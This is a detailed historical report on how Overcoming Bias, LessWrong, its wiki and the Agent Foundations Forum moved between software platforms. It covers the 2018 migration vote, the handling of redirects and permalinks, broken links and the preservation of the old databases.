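# How LessWrong and the Agent Foundations Forum Were Moved to New Platforms

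## The sites and the order of the moves

LessWrong is a community blog and forum about human rationality. The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller site on the same software, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Both sites include writing that is older than the sites themselves. Some of it first appeared on a group blog that began in 2006, some on a research forum that the Alignment Forum replaced in 2018, and several hundred reference pages come from a wiki that used to be separate. All of this writing went through at least one of four moves between 2009 and 2020, each to new software and new web addresses.

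### The sites

The oldest writing comes from Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in how people form beliefs. The economist Robin Hanson opened it on 20 November 2006 with "How To Join", the first entry in the list of posts in LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias*. A notice from that week, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), places the blog at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and lists Nick Bostrom, Hal Finney, Peter McCluskey and Eliezer Yudkowsky alongside Hanson. A few dozen people eventually wrote for it, but Overcoming Bias' *About* credits most of the posts to Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky worked at the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and most of the Sequences, his ordered series of essays, began as posts on the blog. An archived link in Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*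 suggests that the blog had an address at Typepad, a commercial blogging service, in January 2009. Early that year Yudkowsky left for a new site, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog.

The new site was LessWrong 1.0. A developer at Tricycle, a company soon renamed Trike Apps, had spent the first weeks of 2009 on a project to "repurpose the Reddit source code" (*My First New Site is Live*, 2009). Reddit's users submit links and vote them up or down. The adapted version kept the voting and added full-length posts. According to the old About page, which LessWrong still displays, a vote on a post counted for ten points in the main area and one point in Discussion, a second area for less finished pieces. Those points made up a user's karma, and users needed 20 to post in the main area and 2 to post in Discussion. Editors chose which posts to "promote" to the front page. The page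 lists the Future of Humanity Institute as the body behind the site and Trike as its host. According to the community's own account in *History of Less Wrong*, on LessWrong, activity peaked in 2011–13 and was lowest in 2016–17.

The LessWrong Wiki was a collection of reference pages on the concepts used in the blog's posts. Readers started it on Wikia, a wiki hosting service. In 2009, *wiki.lesswrong.com is live* announced its move to its own address, where it ran on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. The wiki depended heavily on the blog. According to its front page, still online at LessWrong Wiki, a concept can be included only if at least one promoted post has discussed it and another post has later referred to it. When the new site opened, one commenter wanted the posts to serve as journal articles and the wiki as the textbook.

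The Agent Foundations Forum had a much smaller audience. MIRI built it for technical work on the problems in its research agenda, such as how a machine that rewrites itself could keep its original goals, and how an agent should reason about the consequences of its own decision when other agents can predict that decision. The forum opened to the public in March 2015, after several months of private use. MIRI's launch notice lists early posts by Christiano, Fallenstein, Soares and others, with titles like "Uniqueness of UDT for transparent universes". UDT, or updateless decision theory, is one proposed answer to the question about predictable decisions. Many of these posts are closer to mathematical notes than to blog entries, which affects what a move can damage.

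A team under Oliver Habryka took over LessWrong in 2017 and wrote new software for the rebuilt site, LessWrong 2.0. Bloom (2019), in *A brief history of LessWrong*, calls this the site's first full-time development team; the site had previously relied on volunteers. The new version ran in open beta at lesserwrong.com while the old one stayed up at lesswrong.com. After a vote of established users, *LW Migration Announcement* set the changeover for 22 March 2018. The team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, according to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong.

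The same team built the Alignment Forum. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, describes how closely the two sites fit together: one account works on both, every post or comment on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, and Alignment Forum members can promote a LessWrong post in the other direction. Each site keeps its own karma. The Alignment Forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which had become awkward to maintain and, in the view of Raymond Arnold's *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, too narrow in scope. (Habryka's announcement gives the older forum a life of two years. It had been public for three and a half.)

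Independent developers built GreaterWrong as an alternative interface for reading the LessWrong 2.0 archive. It requests posts through LessWrong's programming interface (API) and displays them in its own design. GreaterWrong has a date index that goes down to individual days, and by the summer of 2018 it also had a separate view for Alignment Forum posts.

People writing about AI today may still need a blog post from 2009 or a forum note from 2015, because for many ideas in alignment a post was the first written version and sometimes the only one. The field had few journals that would take such work. One intended for it, *An Alignment Journal*, is still in preparation. Its page for advisers lists Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, with links to his Alignment Forum and LessWrong profiles next to his Google Scholar one. In 2018, a regular author on the Agent Foundations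 Forum asked for an easy way to copy whole passages with their formulas, because some of that content would end up in papers. People also cite posts much as they cite articles. The EA Forum's entry on the Alignment Forum, for example, cites two forum announcements as "LaVictoire 2015" and "Arnold 2018". Such citations usually depend on a web address, so they fail if the address stops working.

### The order of the moves

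| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2006 | First post on Overcoming Bias | LessWrong Wiki |
| 10 December 2008 | Registration of the domain lesswrong.com | *Timeline of the rationality community* |
| 26 February 2009 | LessWrong 1.0 goes live in beta, with no old posts yet | *Timeline of the rationality community* |
| 5 March 2009 | LessWrong 1.0 opens posting to its users | *Timeline of the rationality community* |
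| 12 March 2009 | Earliest entry in the wiki's revision history | *Timeline of the rationality community* |
| After the wiki's opening | Yudkowsky's Overcoming Bias posts move to LessWrong 1.0 | *wiki.lesswrong.com is live* |
| March 2015 | MIRI opens the Agent Foundations Forum to the public | MIRI |
| 20 September 2017 | LessWrong 2.0 enters open beta at lesserwrong.com | *Timeline of the rationality community* |
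| 22 March 2018 | LessWrong 2.0 takes over lesswrong.com | *LW Migration Announcement* |
| 10 July 2018 | Announcement of the Alignment Forum beta | EA Forum |
| 29 October 2018 | Launch of the Alignment Forum; the Agent Foundations Forum is to close within weeks | Habryka |
| From September 2020 | The LessWrong team imports the old wiki, and later reports the import complete | Ruby |

The last row comes from Ruby's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki*, which lists every page the team took over. The wiki's starting date is less certain than the table suggests. Rice's timeline gives 12 March 2009, based on the revision history of the wiki's main page, while the wiki's own front page counts its articles from April. The most likely explanation is that the pages from Wikia kept their revision histories when they were moved, in which case the March date belongs to the Wikia version.

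The moves also overlapped. For six months in 2017 and 2018, two versions of LessWrong were open at once, so the new one needed a second import of what people had written on the old one in the meantime. The wiki stayed on its old software for two and a half years after the blog moved.

### How a post moves

While the wiki was still on Wikia, someone in the thread *Rationalist wiki, redux* asked about a possible move, "can we dump the database? Can we forward the links?" These two separate questions are also the right ones to ask about every later move.

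A post on a site like LessWrong is stored as a record, a set of labelled fields in a database, and the server builds the page from those fields when a reader requests it. For example, the record for "About Less Wrong", the introduction Yudkowsky wrote for the new site, has a title, an author, a time (23 February 2009, 23:30 UTC), a body of text and a score, which is 57 points in GreaterWrong's listing. Three comments are attached to it. LessWrong 2.0 and GreaterWrong produce different-looking pages from this one record.

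An import copies records from the old site's database into the new site's database and converts them to the new format. Somebody has to decide which old field corresponds to which new one, and what to do with a field that has no counterpart. For the 2018 changeover, the plan was for Trike to send the new team a snapshot, a copy of the whole database at one moment. The team would then load everything added since their previous import. People can vote on, reply to and edit imported posts. Somebody has edited "About Less Wrong", for example, so that it now opens with a note that it describes the site as it was from February 2009 to March 2018.

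Importing content does not update existing links to it, though. On LessWrong 1.0, the path of a post began with `/lw/`, followed by a short code and the words of the title. On LessWrong 2.0, a post has a path like `/posts/2om7AHEHtbogJmT5s/about-less-wrong`, where the 17-character string identifies the record. A link placed on another website in 2012 still points to the old address. A redirect is a server rule that sends visitors from an item's old address to its new one. To write one, the new site's developers need to know which old code belongs to which new string. Somebody also has to control the old domain. This was simple for LessWrong because it kept lesswrong.com throughout, but it is harder when a forum's old domain would otherwise have no further use.

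A permalink is an address meant to last for a single item, such as a comment. In early 2018 the new site formed a comment's permalink from the post's address, a hash sign and a code for the comment. A commenter pasted several of these links under *Leaving beta*, the post that opened the vote on the changeover. A permalink works only as long as somebody maintains either the original server or a redirect.

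The other way to keep an old site is a static archive, a frozen copy of its pages that people can read but cannot edit or comment on. This avoids the errors that conversion brings, but the archive sits outside the living site, whose search box and subject lists will normally leave it out. The old wiki now has much the same role. It is still online, under a notice that it is there "as a historical artifact". On their About page, the operators of LessWrong 1.0 had left copyright with each author but reserved a right to "move, archive, or otherwise reprint posts and comments", which allowed either method.

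### What a move can keep or lose

A move can preserve some parts of a page and lose others. This report therefore assesses how well each of eight parts survived each of the four moves.

The address comes first, for the reasons above, and the text comes second. Different programs store headings, quotations and footnotes in different ways, so a move can break a post's layout even when every word survives. The text also contains links, which can stop working even if the text is copied perfectly. For example, "About Less Wrong" links new readers to essays such as "Making Beliefs Pay Rent".

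A post's database record often holds only the address of an image file, and the file itself may be on someone else's server. In that case, copying the database copies the address but not the image.

Equations posed a problem because the two sites handled them differently. Mathematicians type formulas in LaTeX, a markup language in which a fraction or a subscript is a short command. On the Agent Foundations Forum, authors wrote plain text with the LaTeX between dollar signs, as the regular author mentioned earlier explained under the beta announcement. The standard editor on LessWrong 2.0 treated each formula as a separate object. If a conversion misses a dollar sign, readers see raw commands instead of the formula.

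Each comment has its own record, which has to point to its post and, on a site with threads, to the comment it answers. Habryka said that users of the new forum could not delete comments outright because the replies underneath would be hard to display. Overcoming Bias seems to have had neither threads nor votes, since Yudkowsky wrote at the 2009 beta that he wanted to see how both would affect the tone of the discussion. Its comments therefore had to fit a structure that their writers had never used.

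Authorship is a link between a post or comment and an account. Overcoming Bias asked commenters to "only use one name", presumably because nothing stopped them from using several. The wiki at first required a separate login from the blog. A name can therefore remain on a post or comment after losing its link to the person who wrote it and to everything else that person wrote.

How much a vote is worth depends on the site's rules. On LessWrong 1.0, an author earned ten points for each upvote on a main-area post and one for each upvote on a comment. A new site can import either the totals or the individual votes, and it can keep the old weights or change them.

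The last part is a post's place in an index: its position in a sequence, its listing on a wiki page, its promotion to the front page, or its subject label. This information is often stored outside the post's own record, so importing the posts can leave it behind. Without it, a post may be complete, correctly attributed and available at its old address, but a reader who does not already know its title may be unable to find it.

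## Archive or migrate: the 2018 vote and the switch

The people responsible for LessWrong 1.0 could leave the site running, replace it with a static archive, or import its contents into a live successor.

Leaving a site running preserves all its content and features, and avoids the risk of conversion errors. But somebody must pay for the server and patch the software for as long as the site exists, and old software tends to get harder to patch every year.

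A static archive needs much less upkeep. A server that only serves finished pages has no logins to protect and very little that can fail. If the archivists keep the old file paths, old links keep working without redirects. But an archive stores finished pages instead of the underlying records, so it is difficult to build anything new on top of it, the way GreaterWrong's developers built on LessWrong 2.0.

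An import keeps the records in use, but it takes a lot of programming and carries the risks of conversion. LessWrong 2.0 began with about $90,000 in donations for salaries and running costs. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, gave $80,000, and Eric Rogstad, who had helped Habryka set up the site's architecture, gave $10,000.

### Why the old site could not just stay

The idea of closing LessWrong predates the plan to rebuild it. In late 2015, a long-time user who posts as Vaniver asked in *LessWrong 2.0* (2015) whether the site should continue. He wrote that either somebody should make it work properly again as a news hub, an introduction for newcomers and a way of organising meetups, or its operators should close posting and commenting and keep the rest as an archive. He quoted a user who had counted only seven people with more than 100 karma over the previous thirty days. Vaniver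 leaned heavily towards the archive and suggested two closing dates, the end of December or 5 March, the anniversary of the site's opening. He worried mainly that visitors who followed the many links to old LessWrong essays in the community's writing would judge the community by whoever was still posting. Archiving the site would at least be honest, since most of the writers had left.

The response changed his mind. By February 2016, when he posted *upcoming lw changes* (2016), Yudkowsky, Nate Soares of MIRI and Matt Fallshaw of Trike had agreed to a renovation and had given him the power to accept or reject proposed changes, though a Trike developer still decided when a change would go live. The list that year included link posts, which point readers to writing on other sites, and someone in the thread under the post hoped they might be easy to add. In September 2017 Habryka used link posts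 as an example to explain why he had started again from scratch. On the old code, he said, adding them meant three weeks of getting permissions and then hiring a contractor, who would first have to understand a fork of Reddit from 2008. On the new code, he said, he could build them in an afternoon. Habryka was promoting his own software, but the earlier attempt at renovation supports his point about permissions.

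By March 2018 Vaniver was part of the new team, along with Habryka, Raymond Arnold and Ben Pace, and he wrote *Leaving beta*, the post that opened the vote. It gives two reasons against keeping the old site as it was. The first is that regulars had come to see it as an "abandoned ghost town", and newcomers who followed a link to read a Sequences essay would look at the recent discussion, find it disappointing and leave. The second is that Trike had trouble applying security patches to the server and its antiquated code, and no longer wanted to be responsible for the site.

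The ghost-town argument is the weaker of the two, at least as an argument about 2018. The site had been quiet since 2015, but by the time of the vote the team had spent six months inviting its remaining writers to move to lesserwrong.com, so the team had caused some of the emptiness. The site was also still useful to some people. An organiser of the San Francisco meetup replied that lesswrong.com remained the group's largest source of new members. The old site listed upcoming meetups beside every page, and people who had come for an essay would notice one in their own city. In both this account and Vaniver's, strangers arrived through old essays, but the two accounts differ on what the strangers did next.

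The security argument holds regardless of anyone's taste. If Trike wanted to stop, LessWrong 1.0 could keep running only if another host was willing to maintain software nobody liked working on, and none had come forward. That rules out the first option, but it does not help choose between the other two, because either would have relieved Trike of the old code.

A static site had been the main plan before Vaniver got involved. It would have preserved the Sequences, which most outside links pointed to, and needed very little maintenance. It was also the only option that did not depend on somebody volunteering for years of work. Vaniver expected the community to end up with a static site if the vote went against the new site, unless another team made "heroic efforts". The team had said much the same in *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017), replying "Correct" when a user asked whether LessWrong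 would close to new posts if it did not switch to the new version.

### The case for an archive, and against it

The most pointed argument against archiving came from a voter under *Leaving beta*, who had chosen to migrate because "Archive is not a free action". This voter wrote that freezing the site would leave a great deal of writing stuck at its original addresses, where its authors could not edit it. That matters most for technical writing, because an author who finds a mistake in a proof after the freeze can publish a correction elsewhere, but readers who follow old links will still find the uncorrected version.

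However, a page that nobody can alter is better for a reader who wants to know what somebody believed in 2009, and authors who can edit their posts can also delete them. Several other commenters most wanted to protect the fixed addresses that this voter counted as a cost. One of them said that the most important feature of any redesign had always been not breaking inbound links.

Most of the resistance was to the new site, and few people argued for the archive for its own sake. One user, unpleasantly surprised by lesserwrong.com, would have preferred to see the old site closed and left read-only rather than replaced by it. This user believed many others felt the same but few of them were around to say so. Another commenter disliked the design nearly as much but voted to migrate because the conversation had already moved. A third, writing on the old site, found it easier to use but saw no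 point in keeping it when nobody was there.

GreaterWrong partly addressed these complaints, and the team assured GreaterWrong's users that the site would remain available after the move. One commenter thought most users already preferred it, but someone replied with traffic figures in which lesserwrong.com had thirty times as many visits. So GreaterWrong helped committed users who knew about it, but did little for newcomers arriving from a link.

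A larger group wanted to migrate, but later. Some wanted the team to repair the comment editor first, and meetup organisers wanted working event listings. One user could not log in to the new site and feared being shut out of both. The ballot had no option to migrate later, and one voter ticked neither box and explained why in the comment field. A team member answered that he strongly preferred to move immediately, but that if many people made their support conditional on fixing a particular bug, it would make sense to fix that bug first. The team generally thought that the new site should leave beta as soon as it had all the core features of the old one, and that improvements could continue at lesswrong.com.

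Another commenter proposed doing both. The team could put a static copy of the old site at an address such as archive.lesswrong.com, send old-style links there, and run the new site alongside it. If that was too much work, the links could go to the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages. Someone else objected that those copies would probably lack the deeper parts of long discussions. The Wayback Machine collects pages by following links, and LessWrong 1.0 showed those parts only after a reader clicked "load more comments".

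The first part of the proposal doesn't have this problem, and it would have given historians a fixed text while still letting authors edit their posts. But it would also have left two copies of every post, and old links would have led to the copy where nobody could reply. The team chose to redirect the old links to the imported posts.

### The vote

Only users with at least 1,000 karma on LessWrong 1.0 as of 13 September 2017 could vote. That was the day before the team announced that there would be a vote, so nobody could collect karma to qualify. The team sent each eligible voter a link by email or, failing that, by private message on the old site.

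The migration would go ahead unless more than half of the votes were against it. Voting opened on 11 March 2018 and closed at midnight on Sunday 18 March. One user arrived seven days and a few hours after the announcement and found the vote over. The team apologised and said a somewhat longer window might have been better, but added that it had sent messages so that people could learn of the vote without visiting the site. That was true of the emails, but the private messages went to accounts on a site that the team itself said many members had abandoned.

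| | Number | Share of eligible voters | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate | 102 | 27% | 87% |
| Archive | 15 | 4% | 13% |
| Neither | 259 | 69% | – |
| Eligible | 376 | 100% | – |

Turnout was therefore about 31%, or 117 people. It may have been slightly higher, because the two totals leave out anyone who returned a form without choosing. The 87% of voters who chose migration made up just over a quarter of the eligible users.

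The numbers are small, but the people who did not choose would have had to differ greatly from those who did to reverse the result. If all 376 had voted, the archive would have needed 189 votes, including 174 from the 259 people who did not choose, or about two-thirds of them. It got 13% among those who did choose. A gap that large is possible. People who had drifted away from LessWrong were less likely to see the message, and perhaps less likely to care for a revival. But indifference seems a much better explanation for most of the missing votes than an unexpressed preference for static pages.

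So the vote is decent evidence that the old contributors had no strong objection to the move. It is much weaker evidence that they liked the new site, because the alternative on the ballot was to end posting on LessWrong. At least one person who disliked both the design and the timing still voted for migration. The electorate was also narrow, excluding people with 900 karma, whose posts were affected, and the many readers who never wrote anything. Vaniver had described the vote in advance as an "escape valve" in case the project was heading in the wrong direction. That is a fair description, since the vote gave a few hundred people the chance to stop the move to a site the team had already built.

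### The switch

The move itself took place in stages, most of which were over before voters had their say.

1. Before September 2017 the team loaded a copy of the old database into the new software at lesserwrong.com, for a closed beta. This first import brought over posts, comments and accounts, but not passwords. On 20 September the team turned on account creation, and the beta became open.
2. While both sites were open, some of what people wrote on the old one crossed early. In March 2018, a user noticed that comments from the old site's own thread about the vote were already showing up on the new site.
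3. The plan for 22 March began at 6 p.m. Pacific time, when Trike would take its snapshot of the old database.
4. At 7 p.m. the DNS record for lesswrong.com would change. DNS, the Domain Name System, is the directory that browsers use to find the server behind a domain name. Until then the name had led to Trike's server, and afterwards it led to the team's.
5. The import of the newer material would run in parallel, with the new site open throughout. At 7:40 p.m. Habryka announced that the transfer of the address was complete and that the import would take a few more hours.

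This order let the team promise no downtime. The new site already held nearly all of the old material, so it could take over the address first and the rest could be added afterwards. For those few hours, a visitor to lesswrong.com might not have found a recent comment from the old site. The plan also left an hour between the snapshot and the DNS change. Comments posted on the old site in that hour would not have been transferred unless Trike sent a later copy, though Trike could have avoided the problem by closing the site to new comments before the snapshot. Probably few people were affected, because the old site was so quiet.

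After the DNS change, the new site was available at lesswrong.com, but its software still treated lesserwrong.com, the temporary address from its beta, as the main one. As a result, logging in through Google or GitHub did not work properly. In *[Alert] Running Final Migration (possible downtime)*, the team announced a ten-minute interruption at lesswrong.com while it made that the main address. People could keep using lesserwrong.com during the interruption, after which it would only redirect to lesswrong.com.

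### Promises, and the old database

The team made its firmest promise about links. *Leaving beta* says that the move will not break old incoming links to lesswrong.com, and when a commenter asked whether any addresses would stop working, the answer was "No." The team had gone through the old site's traffic statistics to find out which addresses people were actually using, and it planned to watch the statistics for failures after the switch. It also promised that links to lesserwrong.com would lead to the same page at lesswrong.com. At least one voter gave the old links as part of the reason for choosing migration, so this was more than a technical detail. (Commenters were soon reporting exceptions, which belong with the later history of the links.)

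The team said it would add people's old karma scores to their new ones and might then adjust how much each person's vote counted.

The promise about backups answered a question from a user with too little karma to vote. The user had noticed that the old site's polls, both questions and results, were missing from the new one, and suspected that other small things had disappeared too, so they asked whether the team would keep the original database, preferably in several places. The reply was that the team planned to, and another answer mentioned a few copies on different machines. This is the most important of the promises for anyone who cares about the archive, because the original database is the only complete record of what the import left out, and somebody can repair a bad conversion as long as a copy exists.

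Making the database public was harder because the copies Trike supplied contained private messages and email addresses as well as posts. Someone on the team thought it would not be too difficult to produce a version without the private material if people were interested. Another commenter wanted one for statistical work and safekeeping.

No such version seems to have appeared. People have kept asking for something like it, and the answers do not mention one. In *is there a lesswrong archive of all public posts*, a user who wanted to read the site offline asked for a download like Wikimedia's. One person remembered that LessWrong 1.0 once had a downloadable archive of all its posts, but could not find the announcement and assumed the link was dead. In *Feature request (is there a better place to put this?)*, someone else asked for a public download of the site's data with a Creative Commons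 licence. That user read the terms as leaving copyright with the writers and giving MIRI only a licence to use their work. If so, the team might not have the right to release the rest of the data even after removing the private messages.

Instead, people copy the live site. In *why is lesswrong blocking wget and curl scrape*, someone found that the server was refusing two common download programs. The reply attributed the block to a badly chosen firewall default and explained how to get around it, asking only that people identify themselves and keep the rate of requests low. Others have published their copies. The dataset *lesswrong_260509*, on the file-sharing platform Hugging Face, holds public posts and comments that its maker collected through LessWrong's programming interface.

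These copies would be useful if the present site were lost, but they can't replace the old database. They contain the posts as LessWrong 2.0 stores them, after conversion and any later edits, so they lack whatever the import dropped. LessWrong's original code is still public on GitHub, and a determined programmer could probably get it running again. But they would need one of the team's private backups to restore the posts, comments and polls of 2009 to 2018 as they originally stood.

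## Moving the Overcoming Bias posts

Restoring LessWrong 1.0 from one of those backups would still not recover its oldest posts as they first appeared. Yudkowsky wrote them for Overcoming Bias, and LessWrong 1.0 only ever had copies. On his own website, Yudkowsky (2008) calls these copies "seed content" for the new site and mentions that the old addresses forward to them. (He must have updated the page after 2008, since it dates the end of his daily blogging to May 2009.)

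LessWrong opened in February 2009 without the Overcoming Bias posts, which were added only after the wiki had opened. The term "seed content" and the EA Forum's short history of LessWrong both give the false impression that the posts were there when the first readers arrived.

### The plan for a shared front page

By November 2008 both of the blog's main authors wanted to write less. In *Whither OB* (2008), Yudkowsky set out three possible futures for Overcoming Bias. It could find about seven people to each write a good post every week, become a community site where readers submitted and voted on posts, or close to new posts and keep its archives online permanently. He preferred to keep the blog going at a slower pace and start a community site beside it. One reader thought it would be better to freeze the blog at its height than to let it decline. Vaniver made a similar argument about LessWrong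 seven years later.

Early in 2009 Yudkowsky announced a more definite plan. Every post would start on LessWrong, where readers would vote on it. The chief editors would then choose which posts to promote to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as LessWrong's front page. He explained that a promoted post would have to move from one site to the other, along with its comments and tags, because Google penalised duplicate text. If readers did not write enough good posts, he said, the editors might separate the two sites again.

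One reader suggested putting the new site at community.overcomingbias.com, which would have kept everything under one domain name. Yudkowsky kept the separate name, and the old posts later needed redirects between two domains under different control.

The plan for a shared front page did not last long. The Wayback Machine saved the front page of Overcoming Bias (2009) on 7 March, two days after LessWrong opened posting to its users. A notice there summarises seven LessWrong posts, two of them by Hanson, and warns readers not to expect such summaries regularly. Instead, each site would show the other's five newest posts in its sidebar. The eventual transfer went in the opposite direction, moving old posts from Overcoming Bias to LessWrong.

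Midas Oracle, a hostile blog about prediction markets, accused Hanson of purging his co-authors. In a reply that the blog printed in *Robin Hanson*, he said that Yudkowsky had left by choice, to build a community with "fancy comment karma software", and had asked for his old posts to go to LessWrong. Hanson added that the programmers of Yudkowsky's new site had also written the code for his own site. The blog had little reason to invent a reply that contradicted its accusation, so the quotation is probably genuine.

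Overcoming Bias continued without Yudkowsky, but some of its audience seems to have left with him. One reader later complained that the blog's comments had become much worse since LessWrong opened, and guessed that most of the good commenters had been Yudkowsky's fans.

### Whose posts moved

Hanson also told Midas Oracle that no other author had made a similar request. Midas Oracle had noted that four 2007 posts by the economist Justin Wolfers were still on Overcoming Bias, while the addresses of Yudkowsky's posts now led to LessWrong. Since Overcoming Bias leaves copyright with each author, Yudkowsky could take his own posts but would have needed permission for anyone else's.

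The dates of the posts on LessWrong fit this account. In GreaterWrong's listing, every post from 18 January to the end of February 2009 is by Yudkowsky, except for an image test by the user wmoore. Hanson's first post in the listing is "Test Your Rationality", from 1 March, which he published on LessWrong rather than on his own blog. The copied posts kept their original dates, so the archive now starts more than two years before the site began.

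Yudkowsky does not seem to have picked out the best posts to move. The LessWrong Wiki's list of articles includes "Open Thread", "Suggested Posts" and "Congratulations to Paris Hilton" among the essays of 2007. The move also included "Whither OB?", which is about the future of Overcoming Bias, and "Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story… at Less Wrong", whose title only makes sense as a notice to readers on another site.

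If Hanson was right that nobody else asked, LessWrong did not get the old blog's most popular post. According to *Whither OB*, this was "My Favorite Liar", in which a reader named Kai Chang described a professor who put one false statement into every lecture.

Dividing the archive by author also split up conversations. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in posts on the blog whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Yudkowsky's posts, including "The First World Takeover" and "Observing Optimization", are now on LessWrong, while Hanson's stayed where they were. A later book by Hanson and Yudkowsky reprints both sides of the exchange, along with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman, but it includes only the authors' own comments and refers readers to the original posts for the rest.

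### The comments

Readers' comments came with Yudkowsky's posts, under account names such as Robin_Hanson2. The clearest evidence is a bug report in *Issues Bugs and Requested Features*, a thread Yudkowsky had opened on 26 February 2009. Someone had sorted the comments on "Outside the Laboratory" from oldest to newest and found one from November 2009 above a group from 2007. LessWrong did not exist in 2007, so the 2007 comments must have come from Overcoming Bias.

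Not every comment was carried over to LessWrong. Another user in the thread had found a comment on "The Allais Paradox" in Google's index of the Overcoming Bias version but could not find it on LessWrong. The import may have dropped it, or somebody may have posted it on the old blog after the developers made their copy. It is unclear from the user's report which happened, and nobody seems to have compared the two sets of comments systematically.

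Other users reported a missing picture, words run together around italics, and Japanese characters in the middle of an English post. One post, "The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy", had lost its author's name and was marked as deleted, although people could still read it. These reports came from people who happened to notice the faults, so they don't show how common such faults were.

### Counting the bad links

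While LessWrong 1.0 was still running, a user who wrote a program to download the Sequences and extract data from them noticed that many of their links no longer worked properly, and counted them. Yudkowsky often linked his posts to one another, and a reader who follows a broken link can miss a step in the argument.

As a working definition of the Sequences, the user took every post by Yudkowsky up to "Practical Advice Backed By Deep Theories", except the quotation threads. These 702 posts contain 917,854 words, more than the King James Bible. The definition covers much more than the ordered essays people usually call the Sequences, and the user expected to refine it.

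The program checked only those links that pointed to overcomingbias.com. It found 96 bad ones, of three kinds:

- Some led to a "not found" error.
- Some had pointed to a particular comment and now led only to the post above it.
- Some took the reader to a point partway down a post, just below the summary, for no obvious reason.

The user later corrected the total to 92 because four links to the comment section as a whole turned out to work. That is about one bad link for every eight posts. The user did not say how many links to overcomingbias.com worked, so the failure rate can't be calculated.

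The form of the old addresses probably explains the second kind of failure. On Overcoming Bias, a link to a comment was the post's address followed by a long code for the comment. A redirect that recognises only the post's address will take the reader to the right post on LessWrong and ignore the code. A commenter suggested another cause, that people had since deleted some of the comments. At least one prolific contributor had removed everything he had written.

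The count missed many links. The program did not test links to other websites, and it could not detect links *from* other websites to the old blog, which matter more to anyone who cited a post before 2009. It also left out links that went to Overcoming Bias and redirected straight back to LessWrong. Those worked at the time, but they depended on Hanson's site continuing to forward them, and the user thought it a pity to burden the old blog's server with them.

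Anyone with editing rights could fix some of the 92. The comment links were harder because fixing them required knowing which comment Yudkowsky had meant. The user proposed looking up each old page on the Wayback Machine to see which comment the link had led to, then finding the same comment on LessWrong and linking to it. Most of this could be automated, and the user offered to do it if somebody with access would put the corrected links into the posts.

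Someone at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) thanked the user and gave an email address for future fixes. Another commenter worked out the right target for one link by hand. But nobody in the discussion reported making all the repairs, and it is unclear whether anyone did later. The user's offer depended on somebody agreeing to edit the posts, and the person who replied from the Institute did not quite promise to do that.

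### Moved twice

These posts moved again in 2017 and 2018, when the new team imported the LessWrong 1.0 database. Because that database held copies of the original posts, the import could not restore any comments lost in the first move, and it would normally have preserved any bad link addresses still in the posts.

Some wording specific to Overcoming Bias has survived both moves. On GreaterWrong, *Penguicon & Blook*, about Yudkowsky's plans for a book based on his blog, still refers to writing "here on Overcoming Bias". It also places the proposed cover art "after the jump", meaning below the point where the old blog's front page cut the post short. These phrases are harmless and arguably should stay, because Yudkowsky wrote them. But they suggest that the imports changed little of the wording, and a bad link would have been just as likely to survive.

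Because of this, a fault in one of these posts today may not have come from the 2018 import. To find out when it appeared, someone would have to compare the current post with the LessWrong 1.0 database, which is private, and with a copy of Overcoming Bias from before the first move. For that copy, people mostly have to rely on the Wayback Machine. Overcoming Bias showed at most 50 comments per page, so a saved page may not include all of a long discussion.

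### What became of the old addresses

A comment on Econlib (2007), an economics website, shows what a link to the blog looked like at the time. The address, `overcomingbias.com/2007/08/update-yourself.html`, contains the year, the month and a shortened title, almost certainly that of Yudkowsky's "Update Yourself Incrementally". Because the address used the blog's own domain name and not Typepad's, Hanson could change hosting companies and still decide where it led.

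Hanson has changed platforms at least twice. Around the time of the split with LessWrong, the blog moved to the new site he mentioned, which ran on WordPress, a common blogging program. Yudkowsky's posts moved there too. Overcoming Bias' *Monthly Archives* (2008), a page listing the posts of August 2008, includes his "Dreams of Friendliness" and "Harder Choices Matter Less" among Hanson's posts. The page must date from after the move, because its entries carry a star-rating label that the front page of March 2009 lacks. One of Yudkowsky's entries begins with a line of stray web code, so this conversion also introduced errors.

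So for some time both sites had at least parts of Yudkowsky's posts, and the redirects determined which version a visitor saw. Hanson's monthly list showed the opening of each long post with a link to the rest, but according to Midas Oracle, the posts' own addresses led to LessWrong.

Overcoming Bias is now on Substack, a newsletter service. It probably moved there in early 2023. A blog directory that tracks Hanson's posts recorded five in January of that year, none from February to May, and four in June. He had published at least seven in every month of 2022, so it is more likely that the directory missed his posts than that he stopped writing. Substack puts posts under `/p/`, and the new addresses keep the old titles and their `.html` ending, without the full stop. One of Hanson's posts, for example, is now at `/p/on-evolved-valueshtml`.

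For Hanson's own posts, a redirect only has to convert the old address format to the new one. Yudkowsky's posts may need two redirects. For the Econlib link to work today, overcomingbias.com would have to send the reader to LessWrong, and if it used the post's 2009 address there, LessWrong would have to forward the reader to the current one. The LessWrong team controls only the second redirect. The first depends on whether anyone carried the 2009 redirects over to Substack, which is unclear.

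Typepad, the blog's first host, closed on 1 October 2025. *Broken Links from the Typepad Shutdown* (Jarrett, 2025) reports that the closure broke image links on a blog about public transport. Some of its early posts used photos stored on Jarrett's personal blog, which had been at Typepad for 21 years. Jarrett does not have copies of all the photos.

Overcoming Bias could have lost files in the same way, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The text of the posts had been copied from Typepad by the time the blog was running on WordPress, so Typepad's closure cannot have removed the only copy. It could have removed any abandoned version of the blog still at the old Typepad address, and any pictures the posts were still loading from Typepad's servers.

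## Merging the Agent Foundations Forum into the Alignment Forum

When the team rebuilt LessWrong, the old posts stayed on the same domain and kept roughly the same subject and readers. The team's next project, later in 2018, was to merge the Agent Foundations Forum, a small mathematical forum where only invited people could write, into the Alignment Forum, which had a wider subject, different members and, through LessWrong, a general audience. Even if every symbol in a post was copied correctly, the post could now reach readers its author had never had in mind.

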